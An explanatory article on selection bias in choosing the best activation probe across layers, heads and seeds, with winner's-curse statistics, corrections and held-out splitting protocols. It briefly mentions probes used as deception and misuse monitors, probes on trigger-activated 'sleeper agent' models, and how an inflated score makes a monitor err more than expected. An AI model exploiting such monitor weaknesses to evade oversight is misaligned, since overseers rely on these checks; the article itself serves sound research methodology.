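# Selection Bias in Choosing the Best Probe Across Layers, Heads and Seeds, and the Held-out and Multi-seed Protocols That Guard Against It

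## What a probe is, and why there are so many to choose from

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label from a neural network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network holds, and where. For example, a probe for truthfulness takes the activations a language model produces while processing a statement and returns a probability that the statement is true. Researchers usually train probes at many places in the network, often with several settings and random seeds, and report the one that scores best. Choosing the probe this way introduces selection bias, because the highest score reflects luck as well as the probe's quality, and the luck does not carry over to new data.

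Probing layer by layer goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached linear classifiers to image-recognition networks without changing the networks, and compared these probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many points at once. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block, rarely rising along the way. Alain and Bengio were interested in the whole curve. Much of the later work on language models uses only the best point on such a curve, which is riskier.

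Probe scores now also matter for practical decisions. A monitored model already computes its activations, so a probe adds very little computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports that probes use six orders of magnitude less compute than monitors built from medium-sized language models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google DeepMind has deployed probes against cyber misuse in Gemini. Anthropic has tried simple linear probes on "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger in the prompt sets off harmful behaviour.

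### The places a probe can read

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer uses it to compute an update and adds that update back, so at any depth the vector is a running total of what the layers below have contributed, called the residual stream. A layer's contribution comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights.

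Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, write the attention step as

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h \, \mathrm{Att}_l^h(P_l^h x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the residual stream at layer $l$ and $H$ is the number of heads. The matrix $P$ maps the stream to the head's smaller space, $\mathrm{Att}$ mixes in information from the other tokens, and $Q$ maps the result back to full width. The formula leaves out the feed-forward part. A probe on a head reads the vector after $\mathrm{Att}$ and before $Q$, which holds only that head's contribution, while a probe on the residual stream reads the sum of everything added so far. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) searched Mistral-7B, an open model, from the bottom layer to the top. In that model, a head's vector has 128 numbers and the stream has 4,096.

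Any place in the network whose activations a probe reads is a *site*: one layer's residual stream, say, or one attention head's output.

### Making one probe

In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026), Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B received 100 requests with a mildly unkind or misleading slant. It answered 58 and asked a clarifying question for the other 42. The task for a probe is to predict, before the model produces its first word, which of the two responses it will give.

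Jalal-Kamali ran the prompts through the model with its weights frozen and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, at every fourth of the 80 layers. That gave 8,192 numbers per prompt at each layer. He attached the label (question or answer) to each record and fitted a logistic regression at each layer. A logistic regression multiplies every activation by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into a probability:

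$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $x$ is the activation vector, $w$ the weights, $b$ a constant and $\sigma$ the S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting means finding the $w$ and $b$ that give the known labels the highest probability, usually with a penalty on large weights. The strength of that penalty, the regularisation strength, is a setting the researcher has to choose.

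The last step is to score the probe on examples it has not seen. This is essential here because, as Jalal-Kamali warns, a probe with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples will fit its training data perfectly whether or not there is any signal. He therefore used five-fold cross-validation, in which he divided the prompts into five groups, trained a probe on four, scored it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been scored once. The score was 0.63 at the lowest layer and 0.74 at layer 20. From layer 36 to layer 76 it stayed between 0.83 and 0.87, peaking at 0.866.

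### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of examples that a probe labels correctly. If 90 of 100 statements are true, a rule that always answers "true" has an accuracy of 0.90, which is higher than the 0.83 of a probe that labels 83 correctly. Jalal-Kamali's figures are balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracies for each class, so this rule would score 0.5.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. Suppose two deceptive texts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The deceptive text scores higher in three of the four pairings of a deceptive text with an honest one, so the AUROC is 0.75.

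Accuracy depends on the threshold above which a score counts as a "yes", while AUROC uses no threshold and depends only on how the scores rank the examples. The two measures can therefore favor different probes. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained probes on five models to tell vulnerable Python functions from their repaired versions, and reports both measures on 152 examples. The probe on Devstral-Small has higher accuracy than the one on Llama-3.1-8B (0.737 against 0.717) but lower AUROC (0.771 against 0.787). A researcher who looks at both measures before deciding which to report has made one more choice.

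### Counting the candidates

A *candidate* is one trained probe in the search, identified by its site, settings and seed. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads each, such as Mistral-7B, the residual stream has 33 sites, one before the first layer and one after each layer. The heads add 32 × 32 = 1,024 sites, for a total of 1,057. Robbani also read the output of each layer's feed-forward network, which adds 32 more and brings the total to 1,089.

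Bigger models mostly offer more probes to choose from. The layer and head counts below come from Kumar (2026), *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, for Gemma 3, Google's open-weight family, and from Robbani for the other two models. Kumar probed only the residual stream, not individual heads.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Residual sites | Head sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
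| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 8 | 27 | 208 | 235 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 35 | 544 | 579 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 32 | 33 | 1,024 | 1,057 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 32 | 37 | 1,152 | 1,189 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 24 | 49 | 1,152 | 1,201 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 32 | 63 | 1,984 | 2,047 |

Each further choice multiplies the number of candidate probes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares probes on the last token, on the average over tokens and on all tokens. Those three options would turn Mistral's 1,057 sites into 3,171 candidates. Kumar tries four regularisation strengths at every layer, and doing the same here would raise the count to 12,684. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) trains five probes with different seeds on each of its image encoders. Five seeds per candidate would bring the total to 63,420.

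None of these studies trains a probe for every possible combination of choices, and many of those probes would be nearly identical, since neighbouring layers hold much the same information. But searches over hundreds of candidates are common. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained probes on six datasets at each of 80 layers to detect signs that a model distinguishes a test from real use, then picked the best of the 480 by AUROC. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) trains one probe for every attention head, as Li and colleagues did three years earlier. Wiryadi's seemingly modest search combined four ways of pooling tokens with three regularisation strengths, which gave twelve candidates at every layer it covered.

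Labelled examples are much scarcer than candidate probes. Jalal-Kamali had 100 prompts and Wiryadi 152 functions for the held-out score. Robbani compared 1,089 sites, under four wordings of the prompt, on 169 demographic groups. His scores are correlations between the model's internal geometry and survey answers, and picking the maximum inflates correlations in the same way as accuracies. Some studies had more examples. Li and colleagues had 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, and Kumar had 2,000 texts in each dataset.

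A probe's *true score* is the score it would get on unlimited new data from the same source. The fewer examples a probe is scored on, the further its measured score tends to be from its true score. For a fixed probe with true accuracy $p$, scored on $n$ independent examples, the typical error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At $p = 0.75$ and $n = 152$, that is 3.5 percentage points in either direction. In Jalal-Kamali's data, the result on a single prompt changes balanced accuracy by about one point, and the eleven layers on his plateau score within about four points of each other. A few prompts could therefore determine which of those layers scores highest.

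### Three data sets and two kinds of seed

Researchers usually guard against selection bias by dividing the labelled examples into three sets. The probe learns its weights from the *training set*. The researcher uses the *validation set* to decide when to stop training, which layer, head or seed to keep, and where to put the threshold. The researcher scores the probe on the *test set* once, after making every choice, so that the test set influences none of them.

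Splitting a dataset can leave few examples for choosing a layer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), which predicts whether a model's answer will be correct, starts with 1,800 examples per dataset and puts 40% of them, or 720, into the test set. Of the remaining 1,080, it uses 972 to train the probes and only a tenth, or 108, as the validation set for choosing the layer.

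"Held-out" is ambiguous here because it can describe either of the last two sets. Li and colleagues split their pairs 4:1 into training and validation, ranked all the heads of LLaMA-7B by validation accuracy, and reported the top one, the 18th head in the 14th layer, at 83.3%. Its probe had never trained on the validation pairs, so ordinary overfitting does not explain the figure. But they used the same pairs to choose that head from 1,024, so 83.3% is a validation score and probably reflects some luck, though less than it would with a set of 100 or 150 examples.

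Seeds come in two kinds as well. A *run seed* sets a probe's initial weights and the order of its training data. A *split seed* decides which examples go to training, validation and test. The five seeds in *When Softmax Fails at the Top* are run seeds. How much a run seed matters depends on the probe. Alain and Bengio point out that fitting a linear classifier of this kind is a convex problem, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. A penalised logistic regression run to convergence therefore reaches the same solution from any starting point, while a probe with hidden layers of its own may not. The split seed matters for both kinds of probe, since it changes which examples are used to train and evaluate them.

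### How a lucky probe becomes a finding

Suppose that five probes, at five neighbouring layers, each have a true accuracy of 70%. A researcher tests all five on the same 40 statements, and they get 25, 27, 28, 29 and 32 right, a spread that chance alone easily produces. The probe that got 32 is at layer 18, so the researcher reports that layer 18 detects truthfulness with 80% accuracy. But layer 18 is no better than its neighbours, and its probe will get about 700 of the next thousand statements right. This doesn't look like cheating, since every probe was tested only on unseen statements and every count is correct, but the researcher was wrong to treat the best probe's score as an estimate of its true accuracy.

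The *selected maximum* is the winner's score, the highest among all candidates on the data used to choose it. The *selection optimism* is how much this score exceeds the winner's true score, on average, over many repeats of the selection. It is sometimes negligible. For example, *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) estimates it at 0.001 to 0.019 of accuracy when choosing among twelve layers.

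A small test set can also make the worse predictor look better. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) studies networks that generate human movement. Its pilot used 64 prompts, 12 of them for testing, and a one-number baseline predicted balance better than the best layer's probe, 0.832 to 0.814. In the larger study, the probe did better. Most of the change came from training size, because a probe with 512 inputs needs more than the pilot's 52 training prompts, but the paper adds that 12 test prompts were too few to show which predictor was better.

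The harm from an inflated score depends on how the probe is used. Li and colleagues found a 40-point gap between what probes could read from LLaMA-7B and how often the model answered truthfully, and took it as a sign that the model holds information that does not reach its output. Luck in the probe's score would widen such a gap. They also used the ranking of heads to decide where to alter the model's activations, so luck in the ranking would have led them to alter heads that did not merit it. A misuse or deception monitor with a reported accuracy of 80% and a true accuracy of 70% makes 50% more errors than its operators expect. Probes have also begun to shape training. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, reports that the start-up Goodfire has used probe signals to reward models for how they reach an answer. If a probe's score was partly luck, some of that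 reward goes to the wrong behaviour.

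## How much picking the maximum inflates a score

When a fixed probe with true accuracy $p$ is tested on $n$ examples, its measured accuracy has a standard error, or typical error, of $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At $p = 0.5$, this is 5 percentage points with 100 examples and 1.6 points with 1,000. If the researcher chose the probe in advance, errors in the two directions cancel on average, so the measured accuracy is unbiased. Bias appears when the researcher uses the same scores to choose among several probes.

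### Two equally good probes

Take two probes with the same true score $p$, whose measured scores $X_1$ and $X_2$ have errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them:

$$\max(X_1, X_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}(X_1 + X_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}|X_1 - X_2|$$

The average has expected value $p$, so the whole bias is half the expected distance. The difference $X_1 - X_2$ has mean zero and variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. If the errors are roughly normal, the absolute difference averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, which gives

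$$E[\max(X_1, X_2)] = p + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\pi}}$$

Finch (2019), in *Moments of Maximum*, obtains the same expression as the simplest case of a general formula for correlated normal variables. With 100 examples, $p = 0.5$ and independent errors, the higher-scoring of two equally accurate probes has a score 2.8 points too high on average. If the two probes are right and wrong on the same examples, $\rho$ is 1 and the bias is zero, because their scores are identical.

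### Many probes

With $m$ equally good candidates and independent errors, the highest standardised error stays below a value $x$ only if all $m$ errors do, which has probability $\Phi(x)^m$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over the corresponding density gives the expected maximum of $m$ standard normal variables,

$$c_m = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, m \, \varphi(x) \, \Phi(x)^{m-1} \, dx$$

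where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The expected best score is then $p + \sigma c_m$. The table applies this to probes with no signal at all, whose true accuracy is 0.50. The last column anticipates the effect of correlated errors.

| Candidates | $c_m$ | $\sqrt{2 \ln m}$ | Best score, $n$ = 100 | Best score, $n$ = 1,000 | Best score, $n$ = 100, $\rho$ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.528 | 0.509 | 0.513 |
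| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 | 0.558 | 0.518 | 0.526 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 2.23 | 0.581 | 0.526 | 0.536 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 2.63 | 0.603 | 0.533 | 0.546 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 0.625 | 0.540 | 0.556 |
| 1,024 | 3.25 | 3.72 | 0.662 | 0.551 | 0.573 |

A researcher who probes every head of a 32-layer model on 100 test examples should expect a best accuracy of about 66% even if no head holds any information about the label. The number of test examples affects this bias more than the number of candidates does. Increasing the candidates from 32 to 1,024 raises the bias by a little over half, while increasing the examples from 100 to 1,000 cuts it by about two thirds.

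The same formula applies at other accuracies. The five layers in the earlier example each had a true accuracy of 70% and were tested on 40 statements, so $\sigma$ is 7.2 points. The best layer should then score about 78% on average, which makes the observed 80% unsurprising. Picking the maximum inflates AUROC in much the same way. With no signal and 50 positive and 50 negative examples, the standard error of AUROC is 0.058, so the best of 1,024 independent candidates has an expected AUROC of about 0.69.

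The expected maximum of $m$ standard normal variables is at most $\sqrt{2 \ln m}$, though many texts quote this bound as the size of the maximum. For any $t > 0$, the exponential $e^{t \cdot \max}$ is no larger than the sum of the $m$ terms $e^{tX_i}$, each of which averages $e^{t^2/2}$. Since the exponential is convex, this implies $E[\max] \le \ln m / t + t/2$, which is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\ln m}$. The proof does not require independence, so the bound holds under any correlation, but it is loose at realistic values of $m$. For large $m$, Finch gives the centre of the maximum's distribution as $\sqrt{2 \ln m}$ minus a correction, which is 0.60 for 1,024 candidates.

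The normal approximation is rough in the tail, where the maximum lies. It works well at $p = 0.5$, where exact binomial probabilities give a best score of 0.661 for 1,024 probes on 100 examples. It fails at higher accuracies because an accuracy cannot exceed 1. If every probe has a true accuracy of 0.90, the formula predicts a best score of 0.997 on 100 examples, while the binomial calculation gives 0.982. At a true accuracy of 0.95, the formula predicts an impossible 1.02. For small test sets or very good probes, simulating the binomial counts is better.

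### Correlated errors

The candidates in a real search are correlated because neighbouring layers overlap and every probe is scored on the same test examples. Many probes tend to get the same mislabelled or ambiguous examples wrong. A researcher can estimate the correlation $\rho$ between two probes from the share of examples that exactly one of them gets right. If both probes have accuracy $p$, the expected share is $2p(1-p)(1-\rho)$. For example, if two probes have 50% accuracy and exactly one is right on 10 of 100 examples, their correlation is about 0.8.

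If every pair of candidates has the same correlation, each error splits into a part common to all of them and a private part:

$$e_i = \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\, \xi_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\, \xi_i\right)$$

where $\xi_0, \xi_1, \ldots, \xi_m$ are independent standard normal variables. *Sharp threshold for alignment of graph databases with Gaussian weights* (2020) uses this split in a proof about matching databases. The common part raises or lowers all the scores together, so it has no influence on which candidate wins, and it averages zero. Only the private parts compete, and the expected maximum becomes

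$$p + \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\; c_m$$

At $\rho = 0.8$, $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ is 0.45, so the bias falls by more than half. With 100 examples, the best score among 32 no-signal probes drops from 0.60 to 0.55, and the best among 1,024 drops from 0.66 to 0.57. But this does not make the winner's score more precise. The error the probes share still has a standard deviation of 4.5 points, and an easy test set can raise the scores at every layer by that much.

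Correlations between layers are unlikely to be equal. Layer 10 probably resembles layer 11 more than layer 30, which weakens the protection that correlation gives. Finch works out a model in which the correlation is $\rho$ between neighbours, $\rho^2$ at two steps, and so on. For three layers with $\rho = 0.8$, the expected maximum is 0.42 standard errors above the true score, compared with 0.38 when all pairs correlate at 0.8 and 0.85 when the errors are independent. In the limit of very many layers, the formula for the centre of the maximum does not contain $\rho$, because a long enough stack includes many layers that are nearly independent. In practice, the shared test examples probably keep even distant layers somewhat correlated, so the true bias should lie between the equal-correlation figure and the independent one.

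### Why extra seeds add less than extra sites

Probes that differ only in their run seed are an extreme case of correlated candidates. Five such probes use the same site, training data and test examples, so they share most of their test error, and picking the best one selects only on the small part that differs. If the errors of any two seeds have a correlation of 0.95, the best of five no-signal probes gains 1.3 points on 100 test examples, compared with 5.8 for five independent sites. A penalised logistic regression that has run to convergence gives the same probe for every seed, so picking the best seed doesn't inflate its score.

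The same holds when a search covers both sites and seeds. With one seed at each of 32 independent sites, the expected best score is 0.603. Adding four more seeds per site, again with a correlation of 0.95 within a site, raises it to about 0.615. The search then has 160 candidates, but if they were all independent, the expected best score would be 0.633. Using $m = 160$ in the formula for independent candidates therefore overestimates the bias.

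Seed effects can be much larger when the seed changes more than a probe's starting weights. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine language models 20 times each on mathematics tests, where the seed controlled the random choice of words in the answers. Two of the tests had 30 and 40 questions, so one question moves the score by 3.3 or 2.5 points. On those tests, the standard deviation across seeds was 5 to 15 points. Even with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 20 runs would be expected to beat the average run by about 9 points.

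Picking the best split seed can inflate a score more than picking the best run seed, because each split seed draws different test examples, so the candidates no longer share the same test noise. Someone who tries ten splits, each with 100 test examples, and reports the best one could gain up to 7.7 points at $p = 0.5$. The gain is smaller if the test sets overlap.

### Picking the wrong probe

So far we have assumed that all the candidates are equally good, which is the case where picking the maximum inflates the winner's score most. The winner's upward error can never exceed the largest in the pool, and when all true scores are equal, the winner is always the candidate with that largest error. If one site is far better than the rest, it wins whether its measured score is too high or too low, and these errors average out.

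When candidates differ in true score, the researcher may pick a probe that is worse than the best one available. The *selection shortfall* is the true score of the best candidate minus the true score of the one picked. This loss is separate from selection optimism, which inflates the reported score.

For two candidates both quantities have simple formulas. Let the better probe's true score exceed the other's by $\Delta$, and let $s = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$ be the standard deviation of the difference between the measured scores. The researcher picks the worse probe with probability $\Phi(-\Delta/s)$, and

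$$\text{optimism} = s\,\varphi(\Delta/s), \qquad \text{shortfall} = \Delta\,\Phi(-\Delta/s)$$

With independent errors and $\sigma$ at 5 points, as for 100 examples near 50% accuracy, the values are:

| True gap (points) | Chance of picking the worse probe | Optimism (points) | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 24% | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 8% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 0.2% | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |

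Optimism is largest when the probes are tied, in which case the choice between them doesn't matter. The shortfall is largest at middling gaps, where the worse probe wins fairly often and is worse by enough to matter. On average, the selected maximum exceeds the best candidate's true score by the optimism minus the shortfall. The selected maximum can therefore be close to the best candidate's true score and still be far above the selected probe's true score.

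Both losses can be large in a search over many heads. Suppose one head in 1,024 has a true accuracy of 65% and the others have no signal. On 100 examples, the best of the useless heads scores around 66%, so the good head scores highest only about four times in ten. In the other searches, the researcher picks a probe that is no better than a coin toss. Averaged over all searches, the chosen probe's true accuracy is about 9 points below the good head's. With 1,000 examples, the best useless head scores around 55%, the good head almost always scores highest, and both losses nearly vanish.

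*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, makes the same distinction, calling the optimism the "selected winner's curse" and the shortfall "regret". It shows that the best correction depends on which of the two the decision-maker cares about. Lowering every score by the same amount removes the optimism on average but doesn't change the ranking, so the shortfall stays the same. If all the scores are equally noisy and the researcher knows nothing else about the candidates, no rule does better on average than picking the top scorer.

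Measured gaps often combine the two losses. In Robbani's search, the best head for groups defined by age and party had a correlation of 0.74 with the survey answers. When he chose the head on half of the groups and scored it on the other half, or chose it on three prompt wordings and scored it on the fourth, the correlation fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. For race and religion, it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32. Part of each drop is optimism, but choosing on half the groups also leads to worse choices, and a head that suits three wordings may not suit the fourth. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found a much smaller average gap of 0.034 in models of brain recordings, though one gap was 0.191.

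### Shrinking the scores

Statisticians have developed methods that correct the winner's score without new data. One group of methods, empirical Bayes, uses the scores of all the candidates to work out how much of the winner's lead is likely to be noise. Assume that each measured score $z$ is the candidate's true score plus normal noise with known variance $\sigma^2$, and that the true scores come from some unknown distribution. Then the expected true score of a candidate, given its measured score, is

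$$E[\text{true score} \mid z] = z + \sigma^2 \frac{d}{dz} \log f(z)$$

where $f$ is the density of the measured scores of all candidates together. This is Tweedie's formula, which Robbins first reported in 1956 and whose merits and limits Efron (2011) examined in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*. The researcher never needs to know the distribution of true scores, only the histogram of measured ones. Above the peak of the histogram the density is falling, so its slope is negative and the formula pulls high scores down.

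The analyst sorts the estimates into bins of equal width, fits a smooth curve to the logarithm of the density and reads off its slope, as *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes for genetics. If the true scores are themselves normal, the formula shrinks every score towards the average by the same factor. Suppose 1,024 heads average 0.55 on 100 examples, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Noise alone would give a standard deviation of 0.05, so the variance of the true scores is $0.06^2 - 0.05^2 = 0.0011$, or 31% of the total. Each head keeps 31% of its distance from the average, and a winner at 0.75 shrinks to 0.61.

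Probe scores violate several of the formula's assumptions. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) points out that Efron's method treats the estimates as independent. Noise that all the heads share shifts the whole histogram, and the shift can't be detected from the histogram alone. If an easy test set lifts every no-signal head by 4 points, the correction shrinks the winner towards 0.54 instead of 0.50. With shared noise, the formula should also use only the variance of each head's own noise, $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, because the full $\sigma^2$ shrinks the scores too much. Accuracies are also bounded and only roughly normal. *Irrational Exuberance* (2019) adapts the formula to probabilities by using a beta distribution, which keeps the corrected value between 0 and 1.

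The winner's correction also depends on the slope of the histogram at its far end, where there are only a few candidates to estimate it from. *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) shows that an error in the slope changes the corrected score by $\sigma^2$ times that error. It also extends the formula to estimates with known attributes, so that each one shrinks towards others like it. For probes the attribute could be depth, so a middle-layer head would shrink towards other middle-layer heads. With 32 layers rather than 1,024 heads, though, there are hardly enough scores to estimate any curve.

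### Correcting for the win itself

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) treats the true scores as fixed, makes no assumption about how they are distributed, and corrects the winner's measured score for the fact that it won. If the errors are independent, the winner's score follows a normal distribution with everything below the runner-up's score cut off, because a probe can win only by scoring above the runner-up. The paper's conditional estimate is the true score at which the observed score would be the median of this truncated distribution. Over many searches won by the same probe, this estimate is too high as often as it is too low.

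The correction grows as the gap between the winner and the runner-up shrinks. For a winner at 0.66 with a standard error of 0.05, the corrected estimate is 0.65 if the runner-up scored 0.60, 0.59 if it scored 0.64, and 0.50 if it scored 0.65. On a test set of 100 examples, raising the runner-up from 64 to 65 correct answers therefore lowers the winner's corrected estimate by 9 points. If the two tie, the corrected estimate has no finite value, and ties at the top are common when many heads share a small test set.

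Another option, which Andrews and his co-authors call the projection approach, is to widen every candidate's confidence interval until the intervals cover all the true scores simultaneously with 95% probability. For 1,024 independent probes, this means going out about 4.06 standard errors instead of 1.96, or about 20 points either side on 100 examples. Andrews and his co-authors recommend a hybrid, which first computes a very wide projection interval and then applies the conditional method on the assumption that the true score lies inside it. This prevents the extreme answers that near-ties produce, but *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) notes that the hybrid's guarantee holds only on average over all possible winners, not for each winner separately.

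Their main example is JOBSTART, a randomised trial of job training for American high-school dropouts at 13 sites in the 1980s. The San Jose site raised earnings over two years by more than $6,500 per person, while the effects elsewhere were small. The US Department of Labor then had the programme copied at 12 new sites, where the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135. Andrews and colleagues conclude that selection cannot explain the failure, and that the programme probably relied on local conditions such as its ties to employers in San Jose. Although the best site's estimated effect was too high in nearly 90% of simulations based on the trial, by a median of almost $2,000, San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that the conditional and hybrid corrections changed its actual estimate by at most $3. When a probe with a clear lead does worse on new data, the reason may likewise be that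 the new data differ.

The results differ when the top candidates are nearly tied. In a second application, they looked for the neighbourhoods in each of the 50 largest US commuting zones where children from poorer families later earn most. The uncorrected estimates put the average gain from moving there at 12.25 percentile points of adult income. The hybrid correction lowered this to 10.27 and the conditional one to 8.19. The intervals averaged 1.13 points wide without correction, 3.58 with the hybrid method and 21.46 with the conditional method. They also tried empirical Bayes, assuming that true effects are normally distributed. In simulations, its intervals contained the true value as little as 1% of the time in some zones and over 80% in others, and coverage was lower on average where the normal distribution fitted badly.

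### When a correction can stand in for fresh data

Scoring on fresh examples needs none of these assumptions. If the researcher fixes the winner and then scores it on 100 new examples, the score is unbiased no matter how many candidates the search included or how their errors correlate. Its 95% interval is about ±10 points, half as wide as the projection interval for 1,024 heads on the original 100 examples. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) adds that the hybrid method needs normal errors with a known or estimable covariance. With probes, the covariance has to come from the same small test set as the scores.

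Setting aside part of the existing data, unlike collecting new data, leaves fewer examples to choose with. In the JOBSTART simulations, choosing the site on half of the data lowered the true effect at the chosen site by $514 on average, over a quarter of its value. So splitting removes optimism but can increase the shortfall. When examples are few and more would be hard to get, the best argument for analytic corrections is that they let the researcher choose with all the data. Tweedie's formula suits searches over hundreds of heads with a smooth spread of scores, and the hybrid method suits a short list of layers whose errors the researcher can compare example by example.

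Readers of a published result can also use corrections without access to the activations, but they need more than the winning score. Tweedie's formula requires all the scores, and the conditional method requires at least the runner-up's as well. If a paper gives only the number of candidates $m$ and the number of independent test examples $n$, the reader can still bound the selection optimism of an accuracy by $\sqrt{\ln m/(2n)}$. This bound doesn't depend on the normal approximation, the true scores or the correlations between candidates. For 1,024 heads, it is 19 percentage points with 100 test examples and 6 points with 1,000.

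## Dividing the data, stopping training and choosing the probe

Few researchers can collect fresh examples after a search, so most set some aside before it starts. They divide the labelled examples into training, validation and test sets. The score they report is free of selection optimism if they work in this order:

1. Fix the split seed and divide the examples once, before training anything. All candidates use the same division.
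2. Keep related examples together. Examples that share a question, a template, a document or a person all go to the same set.
3. Fit the scaling on the training set. Most probes work on activations rescaled to mean zero and variance one. The means and variances come from the training examples alone, and the same numbers then rescale the other two sets.
4. Train every candidate on the training set.
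5. Score every candidate on the validation set and choose one, by a rule written down in advance. Choose the threshold here too.
6. Score the chosen probe once on the test set, and report that score whatever it is.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, trained probes to predict what kind of event would come next in a story, using 500 stories from each of four language models. For each model they used 300 stories for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing, and never divided a story between sets. They chose the regularisation strength on the validation stories, then one layer per model, and took the reported scores from the test stories.

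The final score is unbiased because the chosen probe has had no chance to profit from luck in the test examples. Write $D$ for the training and validation data, $\hat{\jmath}$ for the candidate chosen with them, and $\theta_j$ for the true score of candidate $j$. Given $D$, the winner is one particular probe, and the test examples are a new random sample for it, so

$$E[\text{test score of } \hat{\jmath} \mid D] = \theta_{\hat{\jmath}}$$

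This holds for any number of candidates. But the test score doesn't show the shortfall, because it measures only the selected probe.

The scaling step usually matters least, because means and variances are computed without labels. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, built a teaching example in which it does matter, using 240 recordings in four batches, each with its own offset and share of positives. Accuracy was 88.3% with scaling on all 240 recordings and 82.5% with scaling on the training part alone. They designed the data to make the effect visible and expect a smaller one in large, uniform datasets. The rule of fitting only on the training part also covers any other step that learns from the data, such as compressing the activations to their main directions of variation.

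### Keeping related examples together

The test score is unbiased only if the test examples are independent of those used to train and choose the probe. Examples in probing datasets are often not independent, because researchers write several questions about one person, fill one template with many names, or record activations at many points in one text.

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, compared two ways of splitting ScientistQA, a dataset with several questions about each person. They used a small neural-network probe to predict from Llama's activations whether the model had answered correctly. The probe's AUROC was 0.904 when questions were assigned to the sets at random, but when each person's questions were kept in the same set, it was 0.730 in the paper's text and 0.765 in its table. Evaluation method could explain part of the drop, because the random figure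 comes from single splits and the grouped one from five-fold cross-validation. It probably doesn't explain much, because a different detector, which removes keywords from the question and records how the model's preference shifts, lost only about one point from the same change.

A language model presumably knows some people well and others badly. A probe that identifies the person can therefore predict whether the answer is right without detecting anything about correctness. Tong and colleagues' comparison also shows that a leak can inflate one method's score by 14 points or more and another's by one. If related examples appear in both the training and validation sets, the researcher will tend to choose the site that best identifies people. A properly grouped test set would give an unbiased score for that probe, but the researcher would still have chosen a bad site.

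Leakage is worst when the related examples are identical. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes control probes that should have found no difference between two models, because the models differed only in which random portion of the data they were fine-tuned on. The probes scored close to 1.0 anyway. A bit-by-bit comparison of the activation vectors found exact duplicates, some with one copy in the training data and the other in the held-out fold. Putting all copies in the same fold removed the leak.

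In other datasets, grouping changes little. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) has 1,138 financial questions about 278 documents, and random splitting raised AUROC by at most 0.03. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) kept all variants of a problem together and found differences of at most 0.003 on five models, but its probes were already nearly perfect, which left almost no room for inflation. Grouping is the sensible default because it requires only some bookkeeping and nobody can tell beforehand whether it will matter for a given dataset.

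Baygin and colleagues argue for grouping data by whatever will be new when someone uses the classifier. A monitor for new users needs a test set of unseen users, but a probe for one fixed set of templates can share templates between sets. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026), which studies language models that call software tools, keeps all steps of a task from every experimental condition in one fold. This leaves 96 groups to divide.

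Grouping also reduces how much evidence the examples provide. With $N$ examples in groups of average size $\bar m$ and a correlation of $r$ within groups, Baygin and colleagues give the effective number of independent examples as roughly

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{N}{1 + (\bar m - 1)\,r}$$

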